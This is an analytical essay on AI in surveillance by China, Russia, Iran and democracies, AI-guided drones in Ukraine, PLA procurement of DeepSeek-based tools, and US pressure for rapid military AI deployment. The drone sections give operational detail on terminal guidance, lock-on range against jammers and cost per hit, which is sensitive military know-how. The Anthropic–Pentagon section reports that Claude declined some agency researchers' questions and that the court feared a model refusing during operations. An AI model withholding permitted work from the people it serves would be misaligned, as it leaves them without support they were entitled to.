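A country can build surveillance like this without its own AI industry. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. CIVICUS, a civil-society alliance, interviewed Ryan for Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) and warns that these exports will affect civic life far beyond China.

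The data behind *AI-tocracy* suggest that China exported less facial-recognition technology than such warnings imply, at least until 2020. Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, though they relied on press releases and news reports and will have missed some deals. They also found that a politically motivated police contract tripled a firm's chance of starting to export. Firms in other countries sell surveillance technology too. The same data include a German company that equipped the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau, and Israeli software that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers.

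Russia built its best-known surveillance system largely with domestic software. NtechLab, a supplier to Moscow's camera network, beat Google in an international face-recognition contest in 2015, although Russia has never been close to the frontier in language models. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the trip online, apparently identified him with face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles.

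Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and reported that face recognition had helped police detain hundreds of protesters. Moscow has a specific list of people to look for, which Xinjiang's rules lacked. The software therefore only has to match faces, and nobody has to predict who might become a threat.

Iran relies on even simpler tools to enforce its rules on women's dress. In March 2025, United Nations investigators described Nazer, an app that police and approved members of the public use to report women who don't cover their hair in cars. The user enters the place, time and number plate. The car's owner then receives a text message warning that police may impound the vehicle.

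This system doesn't require AI, because a person does the observing, a vehicle register links the car to its owner, and the threat of losing the car pressures the owner to comply. The message goes to the owner even if someone else was driving, so the system punishes a household for one member's conduct. The investigators also reported face-recognition software at the entrance to a Tehran university and drones that monitor women's dress in public places. Iranian officials have talked about smart cameras since at least 2023, but it is much less clear how often the police use them to identify women on the street.

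### Police use in democracies

Many democracies also use this technology, though only authoritarian states use it for repression on the scale of Xinjiang. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and Ryan and colleagues cite findings of serious racial disparities in its scores. Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs to deal with their backlog. The policing model behind China's platforms, which puts intelligence at the centre of every decision, came from British police in the 1990s.

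Police in democracies make the same kinds of mistakes. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image from a shop camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

ASPI's study argues that harm results from neglect in pluralistic countries but is deliberate in China. That is broadly fair, but intent is hard to observe, and the lack of harmful intent did not help Williams. Legal remedies are easier to compare. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face-recognition result alone. Glukhin also won his case, at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction. A Uyghur whom the Xinjiang platform flagged by mistake had no independent court to go to.

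### What would a frontier model change?

A better general model would add very little to face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts. At that rate, a metro system that scanned six million faces a day would produce about 20 false alerts daily. A longer list of wanted people or worse cameras would raise the number, but a police force could still check them all by hand.

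Language models change what police can do with text. Police in Xinjiang plugged people's phones into a scanner or looked through them for banned apps and files. A language model could read years of someone's messages and summarise them for an officer, which no police force has enough staff to do for a whole population. This does not require a frontier model. A Chinese open-weight model six to eight months behind the frontier can already summarise messages in Mandarin, and it can run on the police's own computers, where no American company can monitor its use or ban the account.

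Cheaper models are also better suited to high-volume work. Screening a billion posts a day, each about 100 tokens long, would cost a censor $10,000 a day at 10 cents per million tokens. At $5 per million, it would cost $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year. A sensible operator would use the cheap model for nearly everything and reserve the expensive one for doubtful cases, much as platforms now do with human reviewers.

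A frontier model might make a real difference in those doubtful cases. If it understood new jokes and coded references as well as a trained reviewer does, the censors could catch them before they spread, and would need fewer people whose own loyalty they have to check. It might also help with minority languages, and a strong coding agent could write the software to connect separate databases that different companies built years apart.

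Other obstacles would remain even with a more capable model. Departments that withhold files from rivals would not share them just because a model could read them, and a better database would not correct a wrong address. Police would also still have to visit the people the model flagged. If it found ten times as many suspects, they would have ten times as many people to visit, unless the state was willing to punish suspects without a visit, as Iran does when it sends text messages.

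## How do armed forces use less advanced AI?

The AI on a drone is usually small and does one narrow job, such as following a vehicle across a camera image. A drone chasing a truck has to locate the truck many times a second, often without a radio link, so it uses its own small computer and can't wait for a large language model in a data centre to answer, as police can. Armies also want larger models for headquarters, where weight and power matter less, but outsiders know much less about how well those work.

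### Why battlefield models are small

Most attack drones in Ukraine fly once, so their computers have to be cheap. They also have to be light and use little power, because extra weight and power use shorten the flight. Large models fail these tests mainly because of memory:

memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A compact model that detects objects in images may have 3 million parameters, which occupy 6 megabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. That is roughly ten times the memory of the largest module in Nvidia's Jetson Orin line of small computers for robots and drones.

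Delay is another reason to compute on board. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials, mentions delays of two to three seconds in the link between pilot and drone. A truck at 80 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres a second, so the pilot may be steering towards a point 45 to 65 metres behind it.

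The link may also fail completely. Jammers drown out the pilot's signal with noise. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that depends on its pilot loses contact just before impact. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

Small models also have advantages. Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry team that analyses drone footage, found that several specialised models were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Developers can also retrain small models quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises incoming weapons by their sound. When Russia uses a new type of drone or missile, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates every station remotely.

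### How terminal guidance works

Many of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by hand while watching video from the drone's camera. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for the final approach. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches a reading of how badly the enemy is jamming the link. If the signal fades, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed zone.
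2. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the system onto it.
3. The onboard software follows the target from one image to the next and steers towards it.
4. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it doesn't, the drone finishes the attack alone.

Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone. A separate neural network redraws the target's outline as the target moves. The company's module, which contains a camera and a small computer, costs about $50 to $100.

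Lock-on distance matters most against a local jammer. If a drone locks on to its target from a kilometre away, it no longer needs the link to its operator by the time it comes within range of a 300-metre jammer. CSIS reports that onboard software can now recognise targets at about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres.

In these systems a person still chooses what to attack. Some modules pick out possible targets themselves, but CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones, all steered remotely by people.

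### Drones per hit

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone has the same chance of success, then on average

drones per hit = 1 ÷ success rate.

| Type of attack | Success rate used | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, typical | 15% | 6.7 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 |
| With terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 |

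The middle row uses CSIS's range of 30–50 percent for the best pilots. Guidance saves an ordinary unit more than five drones per hit but saves an expert only about one, so much of its value comes from replacing a scarce skill. Soldiers can learn to use such a system in half an hour to a day.

The evidence for these rates is thin. They are estimates from interviews, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the modules. Better crews may also have received guidance first. The rates depend on what counts as an attempt, since counting from lock-on leaves out every drone lost on the way. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of its ranges differ fivefold. In early 2026, enthusiasts were still crediting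 The Fourth Law's module with up to a fourfold gain, without trial data to support it.

The drone will probably reach a tank, but it may strike thick armour instead of a weak spot and fail to destroy it. The averages also assume that each attempt is independent, but if a tank's jammer stops one manually flown drone, it will probably stop the next six as well.

The case for buying the guidance modules holds despite most of these doubts. If a manually flown drone costs $500 and succeeds 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $75 module that raises the success rate to 75 percent lowers this to about $770. Even if the true rate with guidance were only 30 percent, a hit would cost about $1,900, and the module would pay for itself at any rate above 17.25 percent.

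Even so, the technology was slow to spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to one in 200 of the about 2 million drones it built that year. Part of the delay comes from the time needed to adapt the technology to different drones. ZIR, a module that also detects targets, can take several weeks to a month to fit to a new drone because each design needs manual adjustment.

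### Decoys and mistaken targets

The enemy can deceive image-recognition software instead of attacking its radio link. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and hide real vehicles under nets and branches. Fog, snow and darkness also make recognition harder. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new images and retraining their models.

Recognising a truck is also easier than knowing whose truck it is. Russia and Ukraine both use many Soviet-designed vehicles, and civilians drive near the front. A pilot who chooses the target can consider where it came from and what other units have reported. If a drone searches for targets after losing its link, nobody can correct its choice. Terminal guidance mostly avoids this problem because a person identifies the target before the software takes over, though the software can still drift onto a similar object nearby.

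An army can sometimes change its equipment instead of adopting better AI. Jamming, for example, can be countered without AI. From 2024 Russian units made heavy use of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but jammers have no effect on it. Ukraine has adopted the method too.

### Russian drones and imported computers

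Russia is also putting AI on its drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone's computer was a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Earlier examinations of the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, had also found a Jetson module.

Ukraine wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to publicise the foreign parts it finds in Russian drones. But parts from a crashed drone are fairly good evidence, since other specialists can identify them. The claim that the V2U chooses targets on its own is harder to check, and finding a computer on board does not show how often its software chooses correctly.

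Russia and Ukraine depend on the same suppliers. CSIS reports that more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones, made by the German firm Quantum Systems, are in use in Ukraine, and these also use Jetson Orin computers. Ukraine has had to work around a Chinese ban on selling it key drone and electronic components. Export controls on such parts are hard to enforce because the parts are small and have many civilian uses. Smuggling one module per drone is easier than smuggling enough servers to train a frontier model.

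The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia and Ukraine as both adding limited AI functions to new drones as they work toward more autonomous systems. It notes that predictable tasks such as terminal guidance and target locking need little memory or processing power. Russia can therefore compete in these tasks even though its language models remain far from the frontier.

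### Chinese procurement notices

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so researchers have no combat results to study. They rely heavily on notices inviting companies to bid for contracts with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

The largest public study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

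The requests cover every kind of warfare. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar, combine satellite and drone images, judge bomb damage, translate Ukrainian documents and produce deepfake videos. One unit wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers noticed that the PLA was particularly interested in finding American ships and submarines, which could decide a war over Taiwan.

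Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. This suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply, but it may also reflect what the PLA leaves out of public notices, since the study covers no classified documents. The figure of 9,000 is a loose measure of AI because it includes virtual-reality equipment and data storage. The notices have disappeared from the internet, so readers cannot easily check the quotations.

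Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests, because a supplier has agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Of the 1,560 winning organisations named in the notices, only 338 won more than once. Nearly four in five appear only once, which is consistent with small experiments.

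State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still dominate the top of the list. But close to three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership, and CSET found that this group won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups. These figures count contracts, not their value, so they may understate the role of the big state companies.

An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private companies founded after 2010. It also suggested that the PLA might put AI directly into its vehicles and weapons because its leaders considered their networks vulnerable. Russian jamming forced Ukrainian engineers to adopt the same solution.

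### Open-weight models in the PLA

An army can run an open-weight model on its own computers and train it further on military material. Chinese military researchers did this with Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, before DeepSeek became famous. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* covers their work. In 2024, researchers including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a system for answering military questions. They built it on a version of Llama that was more than a year old and trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues.

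DeepSeek then became the favourite. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform they searched posts around 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny part of military purchasing. A Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen 2025 tenders mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown's researchers had seen.

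Much of the work that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to do is office work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) reports that in August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. For more ambitious work, another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacks.

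PLA units sometimes want a smaller version of a model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. These models have about 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of R1's size or less. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably another Llama model, because DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

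The PLA also learns from closed American models without running them. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The security company Recorded Future (2025) found PLA patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. Papers and patents show that researchers have worked out a method, but the PLA may never adopt it.

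### From tender to fielded system

A military system passes through several stages before troops can rely on it, and the Chinese evidence gets weaker at each one:

| Stage | What it establishes | Public Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A unit wants something | Thousands of AI-related requests |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to provide it | 2,857 award notices in CSET's sample |
| Prototype | Someone has built at least one | Norinco's P60 vehicle |
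| Fielded system | Trained units have it, can repair it and use it routinely | Very little on language models |

The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle called the P60 in February 2025. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes it as DeepSeek-powered and able to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Party officials promoted it as an early sign of what DeepSeek could do for the armed forces. The term "DeepSeek-powered" gives little detail about what the model does in the vehicle. Steering at that speed requires fast vision and control software, so the language model may only interpret orders.

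In November 2024, the PLA sought robot dogs for scouting and clearing explosives, but IBTimes UK reports that it is unclear whether it received any.

Writers who want tougher policies towards China sometimes skip these stages. Anthropic's paper on 2028, which argues for stricter export controls, refers to DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles." The document McFaul and Bresnick describe is a request for such a system. They too write that the PLA "is deploying" these models, but later say that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. Anthropic may know of other evidence, but its paper doesn't present any.

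The same caution applies to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, whose Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the investigators found that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed. They also identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

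### Doubts among Chinese officers

Experts at the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought DeepSeek's V3 was more suitable, but warned that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the experts either meant a smaller derivative or misunderstood the models.

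One enthusiastic Chinese paper put DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size and concluded that it could run on drones. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek models would not fit in a small drone's memory. Cheung and Lau also found Chinese evaluators who complained of varying delays, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests with too few samples. Others feared data leaks, or tampering by an enemy who can study the same published model.

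The PLA's shortage of combat data is harder to fix. The PLA can use exercises, simulations and foreign videos, but its opponents in an exercise probably won't hide, jam and improvise as a real enemy would. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines reports from drones, sensors and people into one map, takes in tens of terabytes a day. Even data from the same war can go out of date. The Avengers team first trained its models on roadside camera footage, which became much less useful once Russian columns stopped driving along Ukrainian highways.

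Lack of relevant experience hurts advanced countries as well. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The drone did badly against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing a replacement that could change frequencies and fly without satellite navigation.

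Command may be the PLA's biggest problem. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But officers who struggle to judge a battle will also struggle to notice errors in the software's output. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports the same researchers' concerns about distrust within the chain of command and limited combat experience. Commanders who distrust their subordinates could use AI to make more decisions themselves, which would leave less authority with the people closest to the fighting, who are the most likely to see a mistake.

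Cheap tools also require changes in routine, as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict. Zvook's microphone stations cost about $500 each, and a detection usually appears in Delta within 12 seconds. Ukrainian air defenders now keep many radars off, so that Russia cannot locate them by their signals, and turn them on when the microphones detect something. An army that bought the same microphones but left its radars running would gain much less.

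### Tasks that need a frontier model

A frontier model would do little directly for terminal guidance, because it could not run on the drone and its better understanding of language would not help a cheap camera see through fog. It could help indirectly by writing and testing flight software, or by labelling images to train the small model that guides the drone. Ukraine's defence ministry had to recruit volunteers and private teams to label images, so automating this could save a good deal of work.

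Intelligence analysis has more to gain from better models. Griselda, a Ukrainian tool, extracts information from intercepted Russian messages and group chats, and a member of its team estimates that it has cut the human work involved by 99 percent. If that is right, a better model could save at most the remaining 1 percent of that work, so its main benefit would be accuracy, for example in recognising slang, noticing that two reports describe the same unit, or spotting a lie.

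The largest gains are likely in work that specialists can do away from the front and check before anyone relies on it. Hacking is the clearest current example. According to Foreign Affairs, AI-driven advances are expected to reach codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science. If a model found a better way to overcome jamming, thousands of drones could benefit even if none of them could run the model.

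Long-range strikes could combine frontier models with less advanced AI. A Ukrainian drone sent deep into Russia may follow more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and one operator described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that set out the flight minute by minute. A frontier model could help analysts compare satellite images, radar positions and weather as they write such a plan. The drone itself needs only a small vision model that matches the ground below with stored maps.

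Strategic advice is a more doubtful use of AI. The PLA wants systems that predict unrest and international crises from news and social media. A frontier model would probably interpret those sources better than an older one, but crises are rare and each is different, so users would have few chances to learn whether to trust its forecasts. A bad forecast could also do far more damage than a drone that misses its target.

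## What is the case for deploying as fast as possible?

There are four arguments for deploying as fast as possible. Companies learn from users what their tests miss, and sales pay for the next model. Countries that adopt a system early build their rules and habits around it, and armed forces learn to use a tool only by using it. In this section, "the leader" means the United States, except in the argument about sales, where it means a company.

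### Four reasons to hurry

Testing before release is bad at finding rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 10,000 conversations catches the fault is

1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily, and some users would report them. Users also find purposes that no tester imagined. OpenAI learned of the Chinese police campaign against dissidents because someone used ChatGPT to edit the campaign's status reports. This argument is strongest for closed models, because a developer can correct them on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model's parameters once they are published.

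The argument about sales is that companies need revenue from deployed models to pay for training new ones. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), an essay by a student fellow at Georgetown University, cites estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises two- to threefold each year. At 2.5 times a year, a company that spent $200 million on one model would need $1.25 billion for its successor two years later. A company that holds back a finished model earns nothing from it but still has to pay for chips and staff. Investors can cover the difference for a time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, more than any company before it, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But investors provide sums like that because they expect large sales.

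Early sales abroad may also shape how other countries govern technology. Masoud points to countries that bought Chinese telecoms and cloud systems and increasingly copy Beijing's data rules, such as the requirement to store data inside the country. Once a ministry has trained its staff on one supplier's cloud and moved its tax records there, a rival has to be much better to win the contract. Models are easier to replace, as the Ugandan developer who moved from Qwen to Gemma found. The argument therefore applies more to data centres and networks than to models. It is also a reason to arrive early rather than to skip tests. Masoud wants Washington to offer finance, training and policies that partners can rely on for decades.

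The military argument has the best evidence. Skydio, for example, learned what to change in its drone by visiting Ukraine. A country that is behind can match a model within months, but it cannot simply copy the routines of military units that have worked with one for a year. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says his department has long used too little AI and must now integrate it quickly.

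### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its civilian policy in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan argues that good models already exist but large organisations are slow to adopt them, and it calls for a "try-first" culture in response. Regulators would help set up sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools if they agree to share the data and results. This turns the argument about learning from users into policy.

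The plan requires federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also requires a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under the previous administration, and lets agencies limit AI funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective.

The administration wants to sell other countries complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in a White House release (2025) that the goal was to keep the world running on American technology. Companies that sell such technology approved. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed export promotion, and the head of the software company Box praised the removal of "roadblocks."

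The plan is more cautious about risk than this suggests. It concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and it recommends research on the problem. It calls for CAISI to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons development. It also attributes slow adoption partly to a lack of clear risk-management standards, which is a reason to write some rules.

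### The defence department's strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, went further in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. Its head, Pete Hegseth, told the department's leaders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, but in a memorandum it could also mean agreement between departments.

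His orders are specific:

- Units should have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to deliver on this schedule becomes a main criterion for buying a model.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- An office that refuses a request for data from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Within 180 days, by early July 2026, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use."

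Hegseth also wants to give AI models to three million staff, collect feedback within days and fund projects mainly based on how much people use them and what they achieve. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk a budget review.

If approvals met the 30-day target, American forces would get a model five to seven months before China built its equal. Under the 12-month approvals that Graylin describes, they get it afterward. Part of a 12-month approval is presumably unnecessary paperwork, but part of it is testing. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where obstacles should be removed, and it does not estimate the failures that might follow. Measuring success partly by use is another problem, because a unit ordered to use a bad tool may use it often.

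### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, the company refused Hegseth's request to drop those limits.

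Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes that he signed the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it. The designation keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department.

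Hegseth based his designations of Anthropic on two laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the designation made under a defence purchasing law. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

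The courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the appeals court accepted Lin's conclusions that the purchasing law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the majority held that the 2018 act does not require one. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

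*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives reasons to doubt the strength of this evidence. It reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

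Commanders need to know that a tool will work, but every AI company trains its models and nearly all update them, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former security officials from both parties backed a rehearing and warned that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards.

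On 18 November, the government asked the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The designation remains in effect until the court rules otherwise.

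On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms of use rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two limits in the original dispute. He also said the department did not use Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

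The January strategy calls for both the newest models and models without limits on lawful use, and the dispute showed that these demands can conflict. When the maker of some of the best models insisted on limits, the department gave up the models. The former officials cited Claude Mythos, with its hacking abilities, as an example of what the government stands to lose.

The commercial effect is less clear. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. But it then raised from investors about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract, so losing that contract alone did not threaten its next model.

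### Trump's position in November 2026

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

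It is hard to tell which guardrails Trump would accept. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) found no new order, bill or rule in the excerpts from his speech. It also quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, where other versions have "globalist". If "robust" is correct, his objection would extend to strict domestic rules.

At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for wider use of AI and for coordination with the United States to keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese account of the talks mentions no specific safety mechanism.

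### Three assumptions behind deregulation

The most detailed challenge to this policy is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. Abiri examines the belief that gaining a month is always worth more to national security than reducing risks through oversight. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he considers false: that a lead lasts, that safety rules significantly slow developers, and that being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

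The four arguments for speed do not depend on these assumptions equally:

| Argument for speed | If a lead does not last | If rules barely slow developers | If haste removes more security than it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reveal faults | Survives | Survives, but is no reason to drop rules | Survives for faults that are cheap to undo |
| Sales pay for the next model | Survives for the company, weak for the country | Survives, but is no reason to drop rules | Fails for the country |
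| Early adoption sets standards abroad | Survives where switching is costly | Survives, but is no reason to drop rules | Fails for insecure systems |
| Armed forces learn by use | Survives | Survives, and still counts against slow military approvals | Survives for exercises and office work |

### Does a lead last?

Abiri argues that leads vanish quickly, citing the best American model's advantage on Arena, which fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. He attributes this to cheaper training, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

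The trend is real, but these figures overstate it. Arena's scale is arbitrary, so percentages on it mean little, and the gap on MMLU had to shrink as every leading model approached the maximum score. CAISI still found a lag of about eight months in 2026.

Abiri is right about individual models, whose advantage lasts for months. America's lead has lasted longer because its companies keep releasing better models before China catches up. On Epoch's index, that lead averaged seven months over three years. So speed can maintain a lead, even if it cannot make the lead permanent.

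A short lead also makes companies more impatient. Suppose rivals will match a new model seven months after its developer finishes it, no matter when the developer releases it. If the company delays release by a month, it loses a seventh of the time in which it can charge extra for having the best model. With a two-year lead, it would lose about 4 percent. A short lead has the opposite effect on the country, because each early release can provide less security.

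### Do safety rules slow developers?

Abiri argues that good rules can speed up an industry. The British financial regulator's sandbox, for example, reportedly cut the average time for approving new products by 40 percent. After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months in recent years. IBM reports that common standards for data provenance cut the time it needs to clear data for AI by more than half.

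Most of these cases are a poor match for frontier AI. The drug reforms made a slow review faster, but a review of 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead. Firms that completed the British sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but a regulator had selected them and they had passed its tests, so they were probably better firms to begin with. Abiri presents an investor survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but the survey asked about digital assets.

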